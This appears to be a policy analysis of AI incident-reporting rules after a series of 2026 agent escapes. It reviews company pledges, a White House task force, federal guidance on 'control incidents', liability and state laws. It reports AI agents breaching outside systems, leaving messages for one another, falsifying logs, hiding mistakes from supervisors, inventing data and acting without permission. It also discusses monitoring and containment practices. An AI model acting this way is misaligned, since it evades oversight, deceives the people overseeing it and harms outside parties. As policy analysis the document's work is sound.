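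Delays in noticing an incident and delays in telling people about it need different remedies. In the wiki case, no monitoring at OpenAI or the AI Office caught the agents. But OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it on September 5, according to Reuters reporting that The Next Web cites. So they probably already knew when OpenAI published its Hugging Face report on August 26.

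The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission had received an incident report on the wiki by September 7. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires. The Next Web adds that the Code's deadlines do not clearly cover a case like this, in which agents did something nobody intended but caused no measurable harm.

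The Australian case shows that a company's notification can be nearly useless. OpenAI emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised for its handling of the breach and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Naming an official for companies to contact and requiring them to send a first report, even if incomplete, would have dealt with both problems.

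### Did voluntary disclosure work?

There is a good case that the existing arrangements worked. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility about a day after discovering its agents' role, although no American law clearly required it to. It later published a long account that included embarrassing facts no outsider could have found, such as the alert in June and the decision to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to search its own records. METR calls the investigation "an excellent precedent", and a harsh legal response might have made the next company less willing to share its records.

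Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its role secret for long. In the Australian and Google cases, where the victim had not publicised the intrusion, the companies took weeks or months to disclose it. The wiki was dormant, so its owners were unlikely to notice anything. These few cases suggest that companies disclose quickly when somebody else is about to. They also suggest that the public is worst informed about attacks on organisations with weak security, which are the least able to detect an intruder themselves.

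Voluntary disclosure may also work less well than the known cases suggest, because nobody can count the incidents that companies kept to themselves. In July, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not prove that their models had caused no incidents. By the end of November, Google and Meta had acknowledged incidents of their own.

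## What did governments and companies change afterwards, and will it last?

Between August and early December 2026, the largest AI companies signed a pledge at the White House, and federal officials set up a task force, published security guidance and offered leniency to companies that report their own failures. Congress did not make reporting mandatory. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

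| Measure | Date (2026) | What it rests on | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment | September 16 | Company promise | OpenAI |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Late September | Promise by six companies | Each company, for itself |
| Super Intelligence Force and its demand for immediate disclosure | October | Presidential decision | The president |
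| Key practices for handling AI incidents | October 16 | Agency guidance | The agencies that wrote it |
| Advice to limit liability for companies that report | Mid-November | Executive advice to regulators | The White House, or a regulator that ignores it |
| Instruction to encourage voluntary sharing of cyber threats | December 7 | White House memo | The White House |

The measures with a firmer legal basis came from laws passed earlier. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August on a date set in 2024, and New York opened its registration portal in November under an act signed in March.

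### What the companies promised

OpenAI's framework covers "misalignment", when a model's goals or actions diverge from what people intend. The company released it with reports of six incidents, all from the previous six months and all involving systems still in development (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes from the people supervising them. Probably none of the six met California's definition of a critical safety incident, which would mean OpenAI disclosed more than the law required.

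OpenAI said that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the leading developers can examine. But it still chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many it left out. They also have to trust the company's word in its apology to Australia over the Medicare breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Microsoft and Amazon are not on that list, although both signed the EU's Code of Practice. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can sue or fine a company for breaking it.

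Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made a similar pledge to President Biden in July 2023. They promised to let outsiders test their models and to share information about risks, and they intended those promises to last until regulation covered the same subjects. Congress never passed such regulation, and three years later those four companies made new promises to a different president.

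A public promise can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers about what it does, and California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A signatory that copied the accord's controls into that framework would make its moral commitment enforceable, at least in California. Companies therefore have an obvious reason to copy none of the controls, or only those they are sure they can meet.

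The government may let the industry go further and police itself. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees such a body for stockbrokers. That body can discipline its members because federal law requires most brokers to join and lets the SEC overrule its decisions. Without a similar law, members of an AI body could quit when it tried to discipline them.

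### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump created to carry out the accord. Its other leaders are Scott Kupor, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, and Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael.

The task force's first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

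No statute backs the word "must", but the administration can pressure companies in other ways. It has placed export controls on Anthropic's models, and Ferguson's agency can investigate. But a company can't know in advance what consequences it would face for an offence, and officials can be more lenient with companies they favour.

"Immediately" is also less demanding than it sounds if it means immediately after the company finds out. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip. Better monitoring would have shortened it, while a stricter disclosure deadline would have saved a week or two at most.

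On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends around February 12, 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

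Michael's job is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and similar problems. He was still working on the reporting procedures with companies in mid-November, so companies had to comply with the demand for immediate disclosure before officials had settled what a report should contain.

### The October guidance

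On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST's contribution came from its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls this the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments where companies test AI models.

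The definitions may be the most useful part of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI, including today's models.) *Key Practices* defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has placed on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. Such an incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. For example, an agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a developer's data centre would qualify. Under California's law, the same event would be reportable only if it caused death or injury, or if it involved deception that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

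"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed and consider the main problem to be the hidden commands rather than a loss of control. A Chinese group's use of Claude to automate its hacking in 2025 would fall outside the definition for the same reason. Michael's system is meant to cover such attacks, so a developer may need to learn two sets of federal categories.

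The agencies also separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while in a control incident the AI system causes the trouble and need not hack anything. Their examples are an agent that operates physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments. The visa applications fit this description well, because the model used a public form in the ordinary way and no computer was compromised.

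The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies judge events by how close they came to a loss of control, while most laws judge them by how close they came to harm. An agent that escapes onto the internet has therefore caused a full incident even if it hurts nobody, and it is a near miss if engineers notice an unguarded route to the internet just before an agent takes it.

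Much still depends on the word "significant". The agencies tell each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list a scoring method as future work, so two developers could classify the same event differently in good faith. The NSA's press release has already blurred the definition by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026), which could be read to exclude an escape that stayed inside the company.

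The ten practices follow the order in which an incident unfolds:

- **Prepare:** limit what agents can reach, preferably to an approved list of network addresses. Use computing infrastructure once and then discard it, restrict messages between agents, and watch for ways to copy model weights. Run drills, and give outsiders a channel for reporting problems.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work.
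- **Respond:** preserve evidence, and stop the activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
- **Report:** coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

Several of these practices address failures that OpenAI reported from the summer, such as the messages its agents left for one another and its decision to resume hacking tests in July. Under the guidance, senior executives should be personally involved in any decision to restart, and someone should tell them the risks before they decide. OpenAI's leaders decided to resume testing without knowing what one of their teams had seen.

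The agencies want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agents did. Ordinary logs may not be enough, because METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched ways to falsify records of their own actions. The company should then do a root-cause analysis, which covers why its safeguards allowed the event as well as what the agent did, and write an after-action report. According to Hoefer, the guidance also gives companies a way to tell the three agencies about incidents and near misses.

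Human attention may be the hardest of these to supply. The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier developers do almost exactly that, because a test produces too much data for people to read. A company could follow the advice by having people check a sample of the data that the automated monitors process, but a sample can easily miss the few messages that matter.

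All of this is voluntary. The NSA and its partners "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but a developer that ignores them breaks no federal law.

The agencies produced the guidance less than three months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, and earlier preparation probably helped them move quickly. The White House had called for work on AI incident management in its AI action plan of July 2025. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting on May 14 where more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed how to manage AI incidents. Officials already had a network of specialists and a list of gaps when the breach happened.

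### From threats to leniency

In mid-November, a month after warning companies about late reports, the task force advised federal agencies at a closed meeting to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The limit would initially last 12 months. Officials reportedly argued that existing enforcement standards might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. Emergent sells software for building apps with AI, and its account relies on an unnamed official, so these details are less certain than those of the October guidance.

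The White House has since moved more openly in the same direction. In a December 7 memo, it told regulators to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity incidents and take any lawful steps to encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo concerns cybersecurity threats in general, so it may not help a developer whose agent misbehaves without hacking anyone.

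The case for leniency is that a useful report exposes the company that writes it to legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid account shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a regulator or plaintiff. But a promise of leniency from federal agencies would not bind state attorneys general, the EU's AI Office or private individuals who had been harmed.

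It also appears to conflict with what the administration said in October. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration embracing legal liability as the way to enforce AI safety. The two positions are compatible if regulators step back and injured parties sue instead. But then the reports that regulators want to encourage would become evidence in the lawsuits, and a company's lawyers would have good reason to keep them short.

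It is also unclear whether the lawsuits would succeed. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts think existing US law may not cover agents acting on their own. Fischer and Presta give the main example, the federal anti-hacking law, which requires proof that someone intentionally entered a system without authorisation. If an agent does this without being told to, there may be no person who had that intent. Negligence claims don't require intent, but the person suing would have to show that the company was careless and that real damage followed.

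Aviation has a much older arrangement for encouraging honest reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report unsafe events to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Pilots can rely on this arrangement because it has clear conditions and has lasted for decades. An AI company that reports an incident next summer would have to trust a 12-month policy that could end before regulators finish investigating.

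### Bills in Congress and amendments in California

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, includes incident reporting. So does the draft Great American AI Act, which would also restrict state laws. The House science committee had already approved its bill to give CAISSI a legal basis. None of these has become law. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills unchanged in the new Congress, but committees will have to start again.

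Outside experts were still asking for action in early December. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told two House subcommittees that the country needed "Congressional leadership" more than at any other time in his career (Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*).

The 2015 act that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats shows that agreement between business and government can achieve little by itself. The act expired during the 2025 shutdown, and although it is back in force, it could soon expire again. In November, associations representing infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The White House is urging companies to share more information, even though it is uncertain whether the act will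 stay in force.

California's legislators heard on August 10 that SB 53 had not covered the Hugging Face incident. They had until August 31 to pass bills that year, which left little time to draft and debate an amendment. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow.

The prospects for an amendment are better next year, because OpenAI now supports strengthening the law and the October guidance contains a definition that legislators could borrow. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, though a two-thirds vote could bring it into force sooner. Governor Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any amendment.

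### Were these ordinary security lapses?

One objection to new AI laws is that the companies simply had poor security. Johnson cites cybersecurity experts who say the test environments lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. The three agencies partly agree. They write that the incidents "highlight the importance of traditional cybersecurity principles", and tie many of their recommendations to a security framework that NIST wrote for organisations of every kind. On this view, Congress could require frontier developers to take a few basic precautions and leave the larger questions about AI for later.

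Much of this is right. Restricting an agent's network access is a familiar precaution, and it would probably have prevented several of the summer's breaches. Compliance with a rule requiring it would be easy to check, and the rule would annoy few people. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes happened over the summer. If so, basic precautions could prevent a great many incidents with little trouble.

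But an ordinary security rule would miss part of the problem. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, so a mistake in setting up a test that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now lead to a breach within hours. Security laws also mostly place the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data were attacked. Hugging Face was in that position in July, while OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, had no clear duty to report under American law. So even someone who sees all these incidents as security lapses should want a reporting rule that applies to the source of an attack, which no federal law yet contains.

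### A wasted window, or a first step?

The government arguably wasted this policy window. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a temporary pause in developing new frontier models, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Companies rarely invite restrictions on their main product. Bipartisan bills were already before Congress. Even so, the administration asked for promises, and its task force did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting.

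The gaps that the summer exposed also remain. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. EU law requires reports but doesn't require an outside investigation. The best example of such an investigation is still METR's work at OpenAI, which took place on terms that OpenAI had accepted.

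The more hopeful view is that voluntary practice usually comes before law, because legislators like to copy something that already works. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 California's SB 53 required every large frontier developer to have one. Hoefer similarly sees the recent federal work on reporting as building systems that researchers had requested for years.

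The October guidance could also gain legal force without Congress, because SB 53 lets California accept an equally strict federal standard in place of its own. But companies would have little reason to choose a wider definition of an incident than California's unless the state adopted the wider one too.

The 2023 pledge to President Biden produced no federal statute, which is a reason not to assume that law will follow. People who cite SB 53 as evidence that it will are relying on a bill that a state senator spent two years getting passed. Still, it is too early to say that Congress has missed its chance. The cyber reporting law passed 15 months after the SolarWinds hack, and OpenAI's disclosure was less than five months ago. But Congress has lost the period when the companies were most willing to accept limits, and that willingness may be hard to recover.

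### What is likely to last

The Super Intelligence Force looks the most fragile. It depends on one president's interest and on leaders with other demanding jobs, and its charter gives it 120 days to reach its main decisions. The reporting system could outlast the task force if Michael finishes it and a permanent office takes it over. The accord could formally remain in force for years, since leaving would embarrass a company, but the signatories will face little pressure to keep its more burdensome promises once the White House loses interest.

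The guidance is more likely to last because keeping it in force takes almost no resources and does not depend on the task force. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents to account for AI. It first published those guidelines in 2004 and has revised them under presidents of both parties. Security teams already use them, so any advice on AI agents added to them would reach organisations that had never heard of the October document.

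Receiving and studying the reports will take staff, but there is no new funding for the work. CISA has shrunk, and CAISSI is still a small office with an acting director. The NSA has more resources but works in secret, so if it does most of the analysis, other developers may learn little from the reported incidents.

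## Which COVID-era lessons apply to AI, and which do not?

Few people have compared pandemic and AI governance in detail, and the main comparisons draw different lessons from COVID-19. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, a June 2024 article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil proposed the White House pandemic office, OPPR, as a model for AI emergencies. Wasil liked that its mandate covered every kind of biological threat, included drills and gave it direct access to the president. Chatham House treats the pandemic as a warning. It compared the responses to COVID-19, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, and found that COVID-19 produced "little or no durable international architecture" despite its scale. It blames the dispute over where the virus came from, distrust of experts and a World Health Organization that could not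 enforce anything.

Neither work covers what later happened to the American reporting duties and offices. The five lessons below are therefore mostly inferred from one or two cases each, and AI differs from a disease in ways that weaken some of them.

### Use standing law, not emergency powers

Laboratories' federal duty to report COVID-19 results ended the same day as the emergency declaration. The lesson that reporting duties should not depend on such a declaration applies to AI almost unchanged, and legislators have mostly followed it. The EU's AI Act and the California, New York and Illinois laws apply without an emergency declaration. The federal measures of autumn 2026 are weaker, because the demand for immediate disclosure depends on a presidential decision and the offer of leniency was initially set to last only 12 months.

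Other countries had the same problem during the pandemic. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy*, a comparative study, found that people in many of them pressed for pandemic-specific laws to restore legislatures' oversight and give governments a clear, limited basis for acting. Such laws are easier to write before a crisis than during one.

The duty itself has to be written into statute. President Biden's 2023 order to AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute still in force, but the duty to share test results came from the order and ended when his successor revoked it. Legislators can still postpone a statutory duty, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk systems.

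### Attach the duty to something companies need

Hospitals report because Medicare could otherwise stop paying them. CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024) describes the warnings that make such an extreme penalty usable. If a hospital keeps failing to report, CMS sends it a warning letter after each 28-day period, up to four letters. The last letter gives the hospital 30 days before CMS may move to end its Medicare agreement, and the hospital can appeal. A hospital that sent nothing would have nearly five months to start reporting.

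Hospitals get a far larger share of their income from Medicare than frontier developers get from any public body. The closest equivalent for developers is permission to operate. New York makes this conditional on registration, but a developer that registered and then hid an incident would apparently face a fine and could keep operating. The European Commission can also order a general-purpose model off the market. Federal contracts might give the government some leverage too, but they could also work against reporting, because SB 53, according to the text AGORA reproduces, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

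The lesson applies in principle, but the threat of exclusion would be harder to carry out against an AI company. The United States has thousands of hospitals, and losing one mainly hurts the area around it. Only a few companies train frontier models, and excluding one would disrupt every business that had built on its models. Officials would hesitate to do that, and the company would know it, so a series of smaller penalties would be more believable.

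The hospital rule's weekly schedule may matter more than its penalty. Most hospitals must report every week, whether or not they have seen a case, so officials notice when a report is missing. AI incident laws require a report only when something has gone wrong, so an official who receives nothing can't tell whether a company had no incidents or failed to report them. California's regular summaries of the risks from internal use are closer to the hospital model, because the state knows when each one is due.

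### Fund and staff the office

OPPR, which Wasil had recommended as a model in 2024, stood empty a year later, although its statute had not changed.

This lesson applies to AI at least as strongly. Outbreak expertise is spread across state health departments, laboratories and universities, and that spread helped wastewater testing survive while its federal budget was uncertain. Far fewer people can judge a developer's explanation of how an AI agent escaped. CAISI, the federal testing institute, and New York's AI office are so small that losing a handful of people could leave either unable to assess the reports it received.

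SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but doesn't fund it. That section takes effect only if the legislature provides the money. Chatham House points out that governments responded to the financial crisis mostly by giving more power to central banks, finance ministries and other existing bodies, so it recommends investing in AI safety institutes now, before they are needed.

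### Keep the measure from becoming one party's symbol

Pandemic rules became a partisan issue in the United States, and nearly all the states that later weakened health officials' powers had Republican legislatures. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites political factors as part of the reason public support for restrictions varied so much.

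AI laws have not divided the parties in this way, though they could. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) labels the California act a partisan bill because both its sponsors were Democrats, and Democratic governors signed all three state laws. But senators of both parties rejected a ban on state AI laws, and the main federal bills have sponsors from both parties. Ordinary voters also don't have to do anything under incident reporting rules, whereas wearing a mask in public showed others which rules a person accepted.

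The lesson therefore applies mainly as a precaution. For AI it may also need to cover companies, which the published comparisons don't mention. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has since asked for wider coverage, and the Trump administration's hostility to the company seems to have contributed to the removal of a federal institute's director. If opponents can present a reporting rule as Anthropic's, the rule's survival may depend on the company's relationship with whoever is in office.

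### Expect a backlash if powers seem excessive

Health officials' emergency powers provoked a large backlash. Between January 2021 and May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority and enacted 191 of them, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023). Sixty-five laws in 25 states limited that authority, while 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health. Most of the 191 laws regulated specific measures that people had experienced directly, such as vaccination requirements and mask mandates. The duty to report data, which fell on hospitals, drew complaints mainly from them and is still in force.

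This suggests the lesson applies much more to powers to stop AI systems than to reporting duties. If federal officials used the emergency authority in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act to shut down a model that many businesses relied on, and the danger proved small, legislators might respond as they did to pandemic closures, by limiting officials' emergency powers. Those limits would also apply in a worse emergency.

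AI measures can also lose support by seeming too weak. In October 2026 a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked, and AI safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A law that angers its natural supporters will have few defenders when companies ask for exemptions.

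### Who holds the evidence

When hospitals stopped reporting in May 2024, the CDC could still follow the epidemic through sewage, death certificates and a sample of hospitals. AI regulators have few such substitutes, because most records of what a model did are on its developer's computers. Even an invited investigator may be unable to publish them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a reasonable concern, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

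Press reports are a poor substitute for mandatory ones. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents mainly from the media. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper also used each set of reports to classify how far the problem had developed in each month. The two classifications agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

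Mileage mattered because it showed how much the cars were used. Press-reported incidents stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the fall was small enough to be chance. California's AI incident reports don't have to include a comparable figure, such as how many hours a company's agents ran. If the number of reports doubled, officials would not know whether AI had become more dangerous or companies were using more of it.

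Outsiders can sometimes detect an incident without the developer's help, as they did with the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki. But in both cases the agents had already reached somebody else's computers. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing an agent that evaded controls inside OpenAI.

Medical records can be wrong because hospitals make mistakes or hide cases. An AI agent, unlike a virus, may also be able to change the logs that investigators rely on, and some of OpenAI's agents did falsify small parts of their records. An honest company could therefore send the government a false account without knowing it, even if the law protected candid reporting.

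### Planning without a historical record

Influenza pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so health planners could roughly estimate how often to expect one. Nobody can do this for major AI accidents. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that older safety systems built trust over decades of practice, often after an accident prompted governments to create them. AI governance has to develop the same ability to coordinate before such an accident and without a long record of incidents.

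A longer record of incidents would help less in estimating AI risk than it does for influenza. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI carries no fixed probability of disaster because the risk depends on what developers and governments do, including whether they hold back a dangerous model. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in the view that careful companies can build AI safely. But even if he is wrong about that, past incidents are a limited guide to future risk because they involved less capable models than the ones companies will release next.

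During COVID-19, governments often could not measure an outbreak precisely, so they had to judge which phase it was in. Abraham and colleagues want panels of experts to do the same for each type of AI harm, using six phases that run from no known cases to rare and well-controlled ones. This could work for common harms such as fraud using deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people). It would be much less useful for a type of accident that has never happened, which would stay in the first phase until it was too late to prepare.

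The lack of a historical record also makes an AI office harder to defend in a quiet year. But this difference is easy to exaggerate, since the White House disbanded its pandemic team in 2018 despite a century of evidence that pandemics recur.

### Switching a system off

A developer can switch off an AI model running on its own computers, which no one can do with a disease. Uber did something similar in 2018 when, as Abraham and colleagues note, it immediately suspended its autonomous driving after a fatal crash. Officials who wanted the cars off the road also knew which company to contact.

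Deepfake software was different because anonymous users around the world had copied it. After adjusting for media attention and the software's availability, Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of data. Incidents fell markedly after TikTok introduced a policy in 2020, but there was no similar fall after later international declarations and laws. The team estimated use of the software from its popularity on a code-sharing site, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The contrast still makes sense, since TikTok controlled a place where many of the videos appeared and no government controlled the copies.

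An AI incident report can therefore be more valuable than a disease report, because a hospital's report helps officials respond to an outbreak, while a prompt AI report may let someone stop the harm at its source. This advantage disappears if the developer doesn't know what its system is doing, as happened to OpenAI during the Hugging Face attack. It also disappears if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, which makes the problem much more like an epidemic.

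### Lasting rules and early mistakes

Disease-reporting rules usually stop working because they expire or lose funding, but an AI rule can stop working even while officials enforce it exactly as written, and California's may already have begun to. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training.

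SB 53 uses the same figure as its threshold, so for most of this year's Claude models, Anthropic would not have to report an incident to California. Its largest models may still be above the threshold. New York and Illinois will start using the same threshold in January. The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is ten times lower, so it covers more Claude models.

McCandlish also said that relying on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That explanation is doubtful, because Anthropic doesn't know how much computing power OpenAI used, and California's definition of an incident would probably have excluded the attack anyway.

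A fixed threshold can become too broad as well as too narrow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of those models could be unremarkable by then, while a more efficient and more dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

These problems support a serious objection to making AI rules last. Governments are writing the rules early, with little experience, and any mistakes in a durable rule will last too. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues raise the same concern about acting too soon. The hospital rule suggests that governments could address this by making the duty permanent and the details easy to change. Hospitals must report indefinitely, but the health secretary decides how often and in what format, and CMS expects to adjust what it collects as health needs and technology change.

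If the old hospital reporting duty had carried a review date instead of an expiry date, the country would still have had data while CMS worked on the replacement. This lesson applies easily to AI, because a late review would leave an outdated definition in force, which is usually better than having no reporting at all.

Reviewers will still have to choose a better definition. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computing power as a first filter to find models that need closer examination, and adding other measures over time. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer competitors. He also argued that leading models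 use about 100 times as much computing power as the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that argument, but the concern about costs is reasonable. A revenue threshold like the one SB 53 already uses for its fines would address much of it.

Measuring ability directly would be more relevant than counting operations, but it is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested setting limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this leaves out the second stage, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Bank regulation offers a possible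 compromise. According to Chatham House, regulators began scoring the largest banks after 2008 and automatically supervising those above certain scores more closely. An AI score could combine computing power, test results and the number of users, so that an error in one measure would have less effect.

Companies can use each review to argue for a narrower rule, and a review changes nothing if the reviewers lack the authority to act. The European Commission can amend its computing threshold without a new law, whereas California's yearly review can only recommend changes to the legislature. The first of those recommendations are due less than a month after Anthropic's disclosure.

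## What should be in place before the next serious incident?

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an AI agent doing routine work inside a frontier developer starts placing and cancelling orders with a company that supplies hospitals. Nobody has told it to. For two days the supplier can't tell real orders from false ones, and hospitals begin to run down their stocks. Then the agent moves on to something else and the false orders stop. Nobody is hurt. The developer finds out on March 14, twelve days after the disruption ended, when an engineer reads old logs.

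The case is invented, but each part resembles something that happened in 2026. It is a useful test because most people would want someone outside the company to hear about it, and most existing rules would not require that.

The fullest set of proposals for closing this gap comes from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Its September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends seven changes to the reporting laws of the EU and the American states:

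- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events;
- make it easier to trace an agent to whoever operates it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbours that reward early and candid reports;
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

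### The invented case under each set of rules

| Arrangement | Reportable? | To whom | By when | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because it caused none of the listed harms | AI Office | No fixed date | The AI Office, if it chooses to |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed | Probably, if the agent broke into the supplier's systems | AI Office | March 19 | The developer; the AI Office can demand more |
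| California | No, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe | Office of Emergency Services | March 29, if reportable | Nobody has to |
| New York | As in California, and only if the model has a link to the state | Office in the Department of Financial Services | March 17, if reportable | Nobody has to |
| US federal government | No statute requires it; the White House task force demands it and agency guidance encourages it | Task force; NIST, NSA and CISA | "Immediately" | The developer |
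| Existing laws with GovAI's changes | Yes, as a near miss in internal use | The same European and state offices | The same deadlines, if legislators kept them | Independent investigators, if the event is serious enough |

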